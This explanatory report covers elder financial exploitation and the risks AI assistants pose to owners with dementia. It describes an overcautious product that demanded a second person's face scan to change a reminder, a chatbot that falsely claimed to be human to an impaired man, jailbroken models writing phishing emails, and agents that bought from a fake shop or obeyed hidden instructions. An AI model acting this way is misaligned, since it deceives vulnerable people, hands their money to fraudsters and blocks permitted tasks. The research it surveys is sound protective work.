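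Both figures can be reasonable, because banks can detect exploitation by strangers more easily than exploitation by relatives. A $30,000 transfer to a new cryptocurrency account looks odd, but when a son buys his own groceries with his mother's card, the bank sees an ordinary purchase. FinCEN accepts that its reports do not prove that scams are more common than theft. The FBI's figures are even less useful for measuring theft within families, since they cover only crime that involves the internet.

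When bank reports described theft by someone the victim knew, the thief was an adult child in nearly 40% of cases. Professional carers were the next most common group, and neighbours and financial advisers appeared rarely. The children usually lived near the parent, even when they took the money through a payment app. They transferred money to themselves, paid their own bills from the parent's account, forged a cheque or drove the parent to the bank to withdraw cash, and most made little effort to hide it.

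The crime that costs victims more appears to have shifted from theft to scams. An earlier FinCEN analysis, covering 2013 to 2019, found that the average amount reported for theft was more than double the average for scams. In the later reports, the median was $33,499 for scams and $23,762 for theft. Averages can mislead here, because removing two very large cases lowers the later average for theft from $98,863 to $70,695. The earlier reports also often described theft victims as incapacitated, for example by cognitive decline.

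### Abuse by attorneys and guardians

Nobody knows how often people misuse the powers of attorney they hold. Most American powers of attorney are private documents that nobody registers, so researchers cannot count how many are in use, let alone how many are used to steal. Bank reports don't provide the figure either, because FinCEN categorizes a daughter who steals from her mother as an adult child whether or not she holds a power of attorney.

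A power of attorney also makes theft harder to recognise. A daughter who has one can move $20,000 out of her mother's account without her mother's password or signature, by showing the bank a valid document that it has good legal reasons to accept. Whether she stole the money then depends on what it was for, what the document allows and what her mother expected, which her mother may no longer remember.

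Guardians have to report to a court, which should make abuse easier to find. But courts failed to oversee the guardian in most of the theft cases the Government Accountability Office examined in 2010.

Lori Stiegel and Ellen Klem of the American Bar Association urged states in a 2008 report for AARP to adopt the protective parts of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Someone making a power of attorney can also write safeguards into it. Lawyers commonly suggest some of the following:

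- requiring the attorney to send regular accounts to a named person, such as another child or an accountant;
- appointing two attorneys who must both approve large transactions;
- listing which gifts the attorney may make, to whom and up to what amount, with a separate rule for gifts to the attorney;
- naming a successor, so that removing a bad attorney does not leave the owner without one.

Regular accounts are probably the most useful of these safeguards, since they don't depend on the owner noticing anything, but someone who understands them and isn't a friend of the attorney has to read them. Requiring two signatures makes theft harder, but a disagreement between two brothers can then leave their mother's care agency unpaid. I know of no trial that has compared these safeguards, so the case for them is based on experience and common sense.

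### A fake government agency calls 644 people

In late 2021, Yu and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago, including Patricia Boyle, tried to deceive older people rather than survey them about past deception. They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people from a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was 86, and 82 had dementia.

Each person got two letters warning of unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The 223 with email addresses on file got emails too. A live agent then telephoned everyone up to twice and asked them to confirm personal details. The researchers put the participants into three groups:

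| Response | People | With dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call back | 441 (68.5%) | 63 |
| Answered or called, but was sceptical | 97 (15.1%) | 4 |
| Went along with it | 106 (16.4%) | 15 |

Nearly three-quarters of the people who went along with the call gave away personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

About 18% of the people with dementia went along with the call, against 16% of the others, but 63 of the 82 people with dementia never spoke to the agent. Among those who did, 15 of the 19 people with dementia went along with the call (79%), compared with 91 of the 184 people without dementia (49%). The researchers did not report this comparison, and 19 people are too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that many of the participants with dementia were safe mainly because they didn't pick up the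 phone.

Knowing about scams seemed to help. People who went along with the call scored lower on scam awareness than either of the other groups, and lower on financial literacy than the sceptical group. Of the 106 who went along, 91 did not have dementia, so a safeguard only for people diagnosed with dementia would have missed them.

The experiment has some weaknesses. "Going along" included people who only confirmed that their address had not changed, and nobody lost money. But the agent used a made-up agency and applied none of the pressure that real fraudsters use, and the participants were mostly white and well educated. Yu and colleagues think their figures understate the real danger. They did not ask participants to consent to the deception itself, and the pandemic delayed the meeting where they planned to explain it.

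Mild decline may be especially risky. *Practical judgment in aging* (2026) found that people with better practical judgement were less likely to fall for scams. It also found that relatives and friends rated people with subjective cognitive decline, who feel that their thinking is getting worse, as more socially vulnerable than unimpaired people, possibly because they still manage their own money without supervision. The two groups did not differ significantly in susceptibility to scams, so the link between mild decline and greater risk is still tentative.

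### Emails written by chatbots

Fraudsters can now use language models to write their messages. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested such emails, with help from Reuters journalists, on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent each volunteer one to three emails. One offered a discount programme for older people and another invited them to learn about a fake charity. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining that the email was part of a study.

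Twelve people (11%) clicked. Because the sample was small, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%.

The reporters created several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, according to the Reuters article that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Five of the nine drew clicks. The article compares the 11% of recipients who fell for the emails with the 5.8% of simulated scam emails that fooled employees at clients of the security firm Proofpoint. These rates aren't directly comparable, because most of the reporters' recipients got more than one email. The reporters' success rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268), slightly lower than Proofpoint's figure.

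The study shows that chatbot emails can fool some older people. It does not show that older people click more than others, or that chatbots write better scams than people do, because it included no younger group and no emails written by humans. The volunteers knew they had joined a study of emails, which probably made them more careful. Clicking a link is also several steps away from losing money. One man who clicked, a retired physician of 85, had recently given his card details to a real fraudster, and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

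*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (2024) deals better with the problem of suspicious volunteers. The researchers told adults of various ages that the study was about how well people understand themselves and others, then sent fake phishing emails to their regular email accounts. Older participants and those with lower cognitive ability were more vulnerable.

### Training bank staff

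AARP's BankSafe is an online course that teaches staff at banks and credit unions to recognise warning signs of financial exploitation and intervene before the money leaves. AARP describes a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees of 82 institutions, in which Virginia Tech researchers compared trained employees with a control group. *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (Virginia Tech, 2019) reports that the trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, against $70 for the control group.

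Trained employees saved about twelve times as much per person as untrained ones, but one customer may account for a lot of the difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that the untrained employees saved $54,384 in total and the trained ones sixteen times as much, or about $870,000. It also lists one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If the trained group's total includes that money, the group's other savings come to about $370,000, and its advantage per employee falls from twelve times to about five.

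A fivefold effect would still be large, but the published summaries don't explain how employees ended up in each group, so it's unclear how much of it to credit to the course. If keen branches volunteered for the training, their staff might have stopped more fraud anyway. According to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, the trained group also reported suspected exploitation four times as often, a difference that one very large case could not produce.

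In 2024 AARP announced that trained employees had helped to prevent the theft of nearly $300 million. AARP estimated this sum rather than measuring it in a trial. It says it bases its estimates on the Virginia Tech study and on self-reported account data, so any error in that study carries over into the estimates.

Training also depends on customers meeting an employee. Tellers notice when a customer seems nervous, gives changing reasons for a withdrawal or is being told what to say over the phone. FinCEN found that thieves and scammers increasingly choose payment methods that avoid bank staff. Payments made by an AI assistant would normally bypass staff too.

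### Donations that continued without understanding

*How elderly dementia patients are unwittingly fueling political campaigns* (Ellis and other CNN reporters, 2024) describes an 80-year-old engineer in Texas who had driven an old car and bought clothes in thrift shops to be able to enjoy his retirement. After he developed dementia, he gave nearly half a million dollars to political campaigns in less than two years. He told his son that he belonged to a network of operatives in touch with Republican leaders.

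In *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*, Wolf interviewed the reporters about their methods. They had noticed in public records that some donors in their 80s and 90s were giving small sums repeatedly. They contacted more than 300 of the most prolific older donors or their families and collected dozens of similar stories. Nearly all the donors had used WinRed, which serves Republican campaigns, or ActBlue, which serves Democratic ones. Campaigns on both platforms pre-ticked a box for recurring payments on their donation pages, so donors who missed it signed up for them.

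A recurring donation set up through a pre-ticked box is a standing instruction, though some donors never knowingly gave it. Others may have understood the box when they left it ticked and later forgotten about it. To the bank, both cases look the same as a healthy supporter deliberately giving $50 every month.

The engineer's son spent weeks turning off recurring donations, cancelling cards and disputing charges, according to Being Patient's *DONATE NOW*. He had recovered about $151,000 of $449,000 when the article appeared. Other families first heard about the donations when CNN called them.

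NOTUS, a news site, found that dormant committees connected with the politicians Tulsi Gabbard and Kari Lake were still receiving recurring donations, mostly from people listed as retired. It couldn't tell how many of those donors still meant to give.

Between January 2022 and June 2024, the FTC received 803 complaints about WinRed and 120 about ActBlue. CNN's reporters found Republican appeals more aggressive and misleading overall, but complaint counts also depend on how many people use each platform and their willingness to complain about their own party. According to WORLD's *Cutting through campaign spam*, the commission has no jurisdiction to ban pre-ticked boxes for political donations. A bill described by Congress.wiki would require explicit consent to recurring donations and let donors cancel future ones immediately.

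Explicit consent would protect someone who overlooks a checkbox, but not a donor who knowingly agrees to recurring payments at 76 and no longer understands them at 80. Immediate cancellation would help him only if he, or someone acting for him, knew about the payments.

An AI assistant could make such payments much easier to find by listing them in one place and pointing out that 40 small donations had added up to $3,000 in a month. But it would have to leave the decision to an owner who still has capacity, since giving a lot to a political party is lawful and often in character.

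### The JPMorgan case

Peter Doelger, the client in the JPMorgan suit, lost far more than the engineer, although nobody had defrauded him. Much of his fortune was in energy partnerships, and his family argued that the bank should have protected him. The suit failed in 2024 because there was not enough evidence about what the bank knew of his impairment.

The losses came from investments, not theft, so the totals above don't include them. A fraud detector would not have helped, because the payments went where he had agreed to send them.

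The company behind an AI assistant might find it harder than a private bank would to argue that it didn't know someone was confused, at least if a court held that the company knew what was in records nobody had read. A private banker knows a client from occasional meetings and calls, and years later people may disagree about how confused the client seemed. An assistant's records are dated and word for word, and a family's lawyers could ask for them.

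### Three ways to steal through an assistant

A fraudster can deceive the assistant's owner rather than the assistant. For example, he calls her, says her savings are in danger and tells her to move them to a "safe" account. She tells the assistant to make the transfer and approves it with her fingerprint. Every security check succeeds because the order does come from her. Some fraudsters will also try to deceive the assistant directly, such as by hiding instructions in an email.

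An assistant that handles calls and letters for someone with dementia also changes who gets through to them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most people with dementia never spoke to the fake agency. An assistant that opened the agency's letter and reported, "Your benefits office needs you to confirm some details," would deliver the scam to someone who might otherwise have left the letter unopened. An assistant that checked whether the agency existed could stop the scam, including for people who would have answered it themselves.

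A thief can also take over the owner's account. Most of the scam reports FinCEN received mentioned account takeover, often followed by transfers to the thief through payment apps. In a technical support scam, the victim may let the caller control her computer remotely. If her AI assistant is open on the screen, the caller can type instructions to it and reach every account she has connected to it.

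Banks usually respond to an account takeover by giving the customer a new card or password, but that may not be enough if she uses an AI assistant. A thief with ten minutes at her screen could add a standing instruction to pay $90 a month to an innocent-sounding company, and the assistant might keep paying after she changed her password. Somebody would also have to review the assistant's instructions, particularly any added during the break-in.

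The hardest case is a relative who tells the assistant what to do. A son may know his mother's passcode because he set up her phone. He can ask the assistant to pay his car insurance from her account, and the request looks much like the dozens of honest ones he has made on her behalf. A power of attorney may entitle him to instruct the assistant about her bills, but not to make gifts to himself. Without one, helping her with her phone gives him no legal authority over her money.

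*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes scams in which criminals imitate a grandchild's voice or face in real time and invent an emergency. In focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, participants often relied on people they trusted to help them spot scams. That works if they ring a granddaughter on her usual number and she answers, but it fails if the person they ring is the one stealing from them.

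Many owners would choose a nearby son or daughter as the trusted contact whom the assistant warns about a strange payment. Most sons and daughters are honest, and they are often best able to tell whether a payment makes sense. But banks identify adult children as the thief more often than anyone else, so an assistant that relies on one of them to respond to an alert or a protective hold will sometimes ask the thief to approve the theft. An owner can reduce that risk by naming a second person who doesn't share her home or handle her money.

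## Experiments, interviews and incidents involving AI systems

An AI system can harm a confused person even when nobody is using it to steal. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York he knew as "Big sis Billie". She was an AI character that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. In August, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters that Wongbandue had had a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its flat and given him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

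His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of the trip. The chat also carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but a notice helps only someone who can remember it and weigh it against the chatbot's messages. One death cannot show how often such incidents happen. The chatbot could only write to him, but an assistant with access to his card could also have bought the train ticket.

### GrandGuard's test of ten chatbots

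Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GRANDGUARD*, cite this death as one reason to test how chatbots answer older people. They were interested in questions that are harmless from most people but risky from someone who is frail or confused, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. They looked for such risks in 25 reports of AI incidents, 1,000 posts from an online forum about caring for older people, and six earlier studies. They sorted what they found into 50 types of risk under five headings:

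- mental well-being, including unhealthy reliance on an AI companion;
- money, including unsuitable advice and failure to spot scams;
- medicine, including unsafe advice about drugs or exercise;
- "toxicity", which here means undue influence, such as manipulation that exploits cognitive decline;
- privacy, including requests for sensitive information.

Three researchers wrote ten sample questions for each of the 50 types. A language model produced 10,000 variations, and GPT-5.1 picked out those with a subtle risk. The finished set pairs each of 3,249 risky questions and 1,953 unsafe answers with a safe counterpart, for a total of 10,404 items.

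Fan and colleagues then put 500 of the risky questions to ten models. They counted an answer as safe only if it mentioned the age-related danger and also avoided helping with the risky act, for example by suggesting a safer way. Seven of the ten models gave safe answers less than half the time. These are six of the ten:

| Model | Safe | Failed one criterion | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
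| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% |

Most of the failures were partial. A chatbot that advised waiting for daylight and a helper, but did not mention the danger of a fall, would fail one criterion even though its advice was good. The scoring also does not penalize unnecessary warnings. All 500 questions involved risk, so a chatbot that added a warning about age to every answer would have scored well but annoyed many competent people.

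GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 graded the answers, including those from their own model families. The researchers intervened only in the 18% of cases where the two disagreed. In a separate check, 20 online participants judged each of 200 sample items, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the labels.

Several models identified risks but still gave unsafe answers. When Fan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each question was safe, it flagged 95% as unsafe, yet it answered only 45% of them safely. An assistant might similarly be able to explain why a payment looks suspicious and still make it. The problem may be easy to reduce. The researchers built an add-on that identifies the risk and gives the model private instructions before it answers. This raised the share of safe answers from 40% to 92% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 56% to 92% for GPT-5.1, but gpt-oss-120b reached only 48%.

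They also trained a detector that classified 96% of questions correctly, but half of the test questions were risky. If one in 100 of an owner's real questions were risky, only about a fifth of the detector's alarms would be correct at the same error rates. All ten chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and each answered isolated questions without access to an account, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's assistants handle money.

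### Safeguards that impaired users resent

Some AI products for people with cognitive impairment already have safeguards much stricter than a warning. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate impairment about the health apps, memory trainers and companion chatbots they used. The researchers relied on seven doctors and seven relatives for information about another 14 people. Everyone with severe impairment was among these 14, so the study has no first-hand account from them.

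Some of the products refused to diagnose and sent people to a doctor, some cut off long conversations, and some asked a series of questions before answering. When one man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a face scan from a second person. He said elsewhere in his interview that this kind of care suffocated him. Another man, whose app kept telling him to consult his family, objected, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the accessibility features had become the barrier, because they added steps and other people to tasks she could do alone.

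Doctors and relatives liked the same safeguards, mainly because a responsible person then checked the AI's advice. Such checks make sense for medical advice. But a reminder set for the wrong hour is easy to correct, so requiring a relative's face scan to change it is more trouble than the mistake it prevents.

Complaints almost disappeared among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against treating this as success, since these people used AI less, expected less from it, and often had someone else operate it. Some may no longer have been able to recognise or express a grievance. One carer said of a woman she looked after, "She just does whatever she's told." But some of the acceptance may be genuine. A man with moderate impairment said limited answers would once have made him angry but now suited him.

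A company that judged its settings by counting complaints would therefore conclude that the strictest ones work best for the people least able to object. It would learn more by asking customers with mild impairment, who can still say what they dislike, and by checking whether the settings had prevented any harm. Interviews can't show whether harm was prevented, and Meng and colleagues asked about health and companionship, not payments.

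### Who should control the assistant

People's views on control also seem to change once their memory begins to fail. For *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), Chang, Reig and colleagues showed short picture stories to 16 older people who considered themselves healthy and to nine people with memory problems, each with a carer. In one story, an agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. In another, it locks the front door when a man with a history of wandering tries to leave, then messages his wife.

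The healthy group wanted a tool that stayed in the background and did as they told it. Many didn't want one yet, and worried that accepting help meant for people with dementia would make them more likely to develop it. The people with memory problems wanted an agent that would speak up for them when they no longer could. One woman of 70 wanted her legal papers to give the agent a role in deciding how she would live her last days. Carers felt responsible for the outcome and mostly wanted the final say, though some also dreaded a constant stream of alerts.

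A healthy participant described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid that her son would stop loving her if she hired another lawyer. Participants thought an agent could object on her behalf without damaging the relationship, because nobody would suspect it of wanting the money.

That assumes no one else's interests influence the agent, which is doubtful if the company that runs it earns money from her decisions. The participants' wishes also conflict. They wanted the agent to know them intimately and defend them, but feared it would tell their children about their driving. When a daughter asks how her mother drove last weekend, the agent can't both keep the mother's secret and give the daughter the information she needs.

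Chang and colleagues point out that an agent would need years to learn a person's habits, but most people who still have that much time refuse to use one. They suggest starting much earlier, with ordinary chores such as scheduling. The consumer assistants released in 2026 may lead people to do this without planning to, because people already let them handle email and shopping for reasons unrelated to ageing.

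Only nine people with memory problems took part, and only one reported a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. They were also reacting to drawings, and someone who approves of a locked door in a story may feel differently when actually locked in.

Other older people are more reluctant. AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), based on diaries from 19 Americans aged 50 or over and 12 follow-up interviews, describes participants aged 80 and over as the most hesitant to give up control to AI. One man in that group did not want a computer running his home but had happily asked AI to compare bids for a heat pump. For people like him, an assistant that only gives advice may be acceptable for much longer than one that acts. AARP did not study people with cognitive impairment, so its findings don't contradict those of Chang and colleagues.

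### Predicting what a patient would choose

An advocate has to know what the person wants, and relatives are often wrong about it. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their likely decision-makers separately answered the same questions about treatment in hypothetical illnesses. The decision-makers predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment wishes with them beforehand. Many of the questions were simple choices for or against a treatment, and random guessing on those would have been right about half the time.

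The following year, Shalowitz and two colleagues tested a rule that uses no personal information. It assumes that a patient wants a treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that it would leave her able to reason, remember and communicate. On the data they used, the rule and the relatives were both right about 78% of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined "patient preference predictor", which would use a survey of many people to estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and records. They argued that it was feasible but did not build one.

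Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested a simpler, related idea. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68, all of whom still had capacity, told an agent based on GPT-4o what they valued in life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only after choosing, and could then correct the agent before the next scenario.

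Participants reported agreeing with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%). In nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its answer after reading its reasons. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases (75%).

Sim and colleagues did not compare the agent with a rule that ignores personal information, but the published choices make that comparison possible. A rule that gave all 15 people the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, or 71%, so what the agent learned about each person added about three correct answers. The rule has an unfair advantage, because the most common answers are calculated from the same people's choices. Even so, the 87% is poor evidence that the agent had learned much about any individual.

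Sim and colleagues think that the agent's reasons may have helped people reflect in the nine cases where they changed their minds. But people could also have abandoned a considered choice about their own death because the explanation was fluent. If an assistant explains its recommendation to an owner with dementia and then records her agreement, that agreement could mainly reflect how persuasive the assistant is.

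The participants disagreed about how much an agent should decide. Some wanted it only to help them work out their values or rehearse hard decisions. One woman would trust it over a doctor or over relatives who wanted her alive no matter what. A man said that for now he could trust only the doctor. Another woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness. One participant said his trust would depend on who owned the agent, a question the picture stories did not address.

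More accurate predictions would not meet every objection. In 2018, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared relying on predictions based on similar people to convicting a defendant on statistics alone, which most people think is unjust even if the statistics are good. That comparison largely doesn't apply to a model trained on the patient's own words. Dworkin's objection still applies, because he held that a choice that merely suits someone's character is not a decision she made. The dispute over past and present wishes also remains, because a model trained on emails the patient wrote at 72 predicts what she would have wanted at 72.

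None of these tests involved money. Doctors have surveyed thousands of people on whether they would want resuscitation, which is a yes-or-no question, but few people have ever said whether they would keep sending a nephew £200 a month once their care bills exceeded their income.

### Fake shops and hidden instructions

An AI agent can understand what its user wants and still buy it from a scammer. In August 2025, the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart website and told Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some attempts, Comet treated the site as suspicious or asked the user to complete the purchase. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking. Guardio also sent an email that claimed to be from a bank manager but came from a new, unrelated address. Comet followed the link in the email to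 a real phishing page and helped the user begin to log in.

These were demonstrations, so they don't provide a reliable failure rate. Microsoft researchers ran a more systematic test that November in a simulated market, where customers' AI agents dealt with businesses' AI agents. Some businesses lied about awards and reviews, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. When the messages contained hidden instructions, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

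Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks using hidden instructions succeeded in 23.6% of tests on its browser agent without special protections and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the agent deleted the user's messages after reading an email that said this was necessary for security. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages may overstate the current risk. But fraudsters can easily try thousands of variations, and a trick that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on many others.

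None of these tests included an owner with cognitive impairment. When Comet stopped and asked the user to finish the purchase, a tester could reasonably count that as a success, but if an impaired owner approves whatever appears on her screen, the fake shop still gets her money. A test for such owners would have to count the outcome after they answered, and would probably produce worse results for every assistant that relies on confirmation.

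### GCAC's 18 scripted tests

A more robust approach is to keep permissions outside the language model altogether. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, describe a system of this kind for people with dementia living at home. They call it GCAC, short for Governed Closed-loop Agent Coordination. A language model reads reports from sensors, care records and relatives, and proposes what to do next. Ordinary software with fixed rules then allows the step or blocks it, according to five classes of action:

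| Class | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and record | Note a routine event at home |
| A1 | Propose or explain | Suggest a review of changed sleep |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that the care plan already allows | Give a reminder the person agreed to |
| A3 | Act only after a named human approves | Share a summary with a professional |
| A4 | Nothing; the software offers no way to do it | Change medication or restrain someone |

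The rules block an action, however useful it looks, unless the person has consented to this use, the recipient is entitled to be involved, any necessary approval is valid, and the information is good enough. Under the decision rule for checking capacity, by contrast, a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk.

The system also keeps separate records of what has happened, the current care plan and consents, unfinished tasks, and results. Every accepted change creates a new version of the records, and the software rejects any step based on an old version. The care plan and the list of contacts can be changed only if the change is authenticated and a human has approved it.

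Medda and Gong illustrate this with a medicine dispenser that has no record of a dose. The person may have missed the dose or taken it from another packet, or the dispenser may be faulty. The agent checks for a known fault or absence, may give a permitted reminder, and keeps the task open until somebody accepts responsibility for it. It is not allowed to conclude that the person missed the dose or to change their treatment.

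They tested GCAC on 18 scripted situations. In one, the person has withdrawn her consent to contacting a relative. In another, a note contains an instruction to change her authorised contacts, a simple version of the hidden instructions that fooled the shopping agents. GCAC handled all 18 correctly. A basic system that responded to each event with a preset action handled two, and a planner without memory or rules handled one.

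Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Medda and Gong derived the tests from the same requirements as the design, and the two weaker systems lacked the features that the tests called for. They fixed the proposed actions in advance, so the tests used no language model. The tools were mock-ups, and no patients were involved. Medda and Gong claim only that the software follows its own specification, which the result does show.

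Their other experiment is more informative because they removed one part of the system at a time, showing which failures each part prevents. Without the rules on permission, the system passed 13 tests and attempted five forbidden actions. Without its record of unfinished tasks, it passed 12 and lost track of every unanswered request.

The version check blocks an outdated standing instruction only if someone has recorded a change. If a daughter with authority over the account has recorded that the payments to the nephew should stop, the software would reject an attempt to make one under the old instruction. Otherwise, an instruction from six years ago is still the latest version, even if the owner no longer knows that the nephew exists. The system doesn't assess capacity and relies on someone else to record it for each decision. None of the tests covers a confused owner who withdraws consent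 in the morning and wants the same help in the afternoon.

The examples of the five classes all concern care, so payments would also need more thought. Paying the care agency's usual bill resembles a step the owner has already authorised, but A2 covers only reversible steps, and she may not be able to get the money back. If every bill needed a named human's approval under A3 instead, someone would have to be available whenever one was due.

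### An assistant followed for years

No published study appears to have followed a deployed assistant through its owner's loss of capacity. Research so far has used healthy volunteers, one-off interviews with people who were already impaired, picture stories and scripts. Assistants that work continuously only reached ordinary consumers in 2026, and dementia usually develops over years, so there has hardly been time for such a study.

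A study that follows people as they lose capacity would be difficult to run. Participants would have to agree, while well, to let researchers watch their accounts after they could no longer consent, and the researchers would need a rule for what to do if they saw a son stealing from a parent. The company providing the assistant might replace the underlying model several times before the study ended. Researchers would also have to repeat capacity interviews about particular decisions, because the assistant's records can't show whether a person had capacity when they approved something.

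Medda and Gong propose introducing GCAC gradually. After a larger set of scripted tests, it would process anonymised or invented service messages without acting on them, so researchers could measure how often its proposals were valid and how often it raised false alarms. A later pilot would allow only recommendations and a few reversible steps. This approach would catch many errors safely, but a short pilot would miss slow changes in the owner.

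Simulated owners could help sooner. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues had a language model play a person with early, middle or late Alzheimer's disease during tasks such as dressing and eating. Fourteen dementia-care experts rated 112 of the model's replies and generally found them moderately to highly plausible, but some replies didn't fit the task or where the person was living.

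A program similar to the one Gangaraju and colleagues used to simulate dementia could play an owner who approves every request, forgets an instruction she gave on Tuesday, or tells her assistant to cancel the care agency. Their program doesn't cover banking, and they did not use it to test an assistant. Developers could run thousands of such conversations to find the most obvious failures before putting any real owner at risk. Passing would show only that an assistant could cope with a language model's simulation of dementia, which experts in this study could still sometimes tell from real dementia.

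## Rules proposed for an assistant when capacity is uncertain or lost

Lawyers, brokers and bankers often deal with clients who may no longer understand their own orders, and their professions have rules for such cases. The rules were written without AI assistants in mind, but they show how much a helper may decide alone, whom the helper may tell, and how long the helper may delay an order.

### Lawyers under Model Rule 1.14

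American lawyers follow their own state's conduct rules, which are mostly based on models by the American Bar Association (ABA). On 9 February 2026 the ABA rewrote Model Rule 1.14, which covers clients with "decision-making limitations" (formerly "diminished capacity"). The State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* (2026) contains the new wording and proposes that Michigan adopt it.

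The lawyer must keep up an ordinary relationship with such a client as far as reasonably possible, which means that the client still chooses the goals. The lawyer may take protective action only if she reasonably believes all of the following:

- the client has substantial difficulty understanding or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, even with support;
- he is at risk of substantial physical, financial or other harm unless somebody acts;
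- he cannot adequately protect himself from that risk.

A client with dementia who gives $200 a month to an animal shelter may not understand the gift, but he can easily afford it, so his lawyer should not intervene. When a client does need protection, the lawyer's options include talking to his family, waiting to see whether he improves, or calling adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. She must tell him what she has done. She may reveal only as much as she needs to protect him, and must first consider whether the person she tells is likely to act against him.

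The old rule gave guardianship as an example of protective action, and some lawyers read this as a recommendation. The new rule drops the example. If someone else petitions for guardianship and the client objects, the client's lawyer may not argue for guardianship.

Supporters called the change "a foundational step forward" in *ABA Adopts Groundbreaking Amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026). A legal ethics blogger replied in *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) that the analysis remains essentially the same. In *Autonomy, Accommodation, Avoidable Liability*, the insurer CNA connects the revision with malpractice claims over well-meant protective actions and a concern that lawyers routinely overreact to apparent incapacity. So a helper can get into trouble by protecting someone too much as well as too little. The rule is binding only in states that adopt it, and several were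 considering it in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

An example in *Maryland's Major Rethinking of Model Rule 1.14* shows why the wording of the rule matters. Mr Jones has made two large transfers in an obvious sweetheart scam, and his lawyer wants to tell his son. According to the article, the old rule failed to make clear whether she could. Under the new rule she probably could if more money was at risk, provided that she had considered the son's motives. Those motives may be harder for an assistant to judge, because it may know the son only from his emails, while the lawyer may have met him.

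### Trusted contacts and holds at American brokers

FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms, requires them under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account, according to its guidance. In 2024, 42% of investors had named one, up from 38% in 2021, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Just over half had not, but nearly half of those were willing to if asked. Asking everyone might therefore raise the share to about two-thirds.

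The rules on protective holds are in FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. They cover customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. A hold works as follows:

1. The firm reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting the customer, has done so, or will try to.
2. A person in a supervisory, compliance or legal role delays the payment or trade.
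3. Within two business days, the firm tells the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, leaving out anyone it suspects.
4. It immediately starts an internal review. The hold lasts up to 15 business days, or 25 if the review supports the suspicion.
5. If the firm has also reported the case to a regulator, agency or court, it can extend the hold by another 30, for a total of 55.

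These holds are optional for firms. The rule also covers exploitation through a power of attorney, so a valid document does not rule out a hold. But it covers only exploitation by another person, so it would not have covered the investment losses of Peter Doelger, the JPMorgan client.

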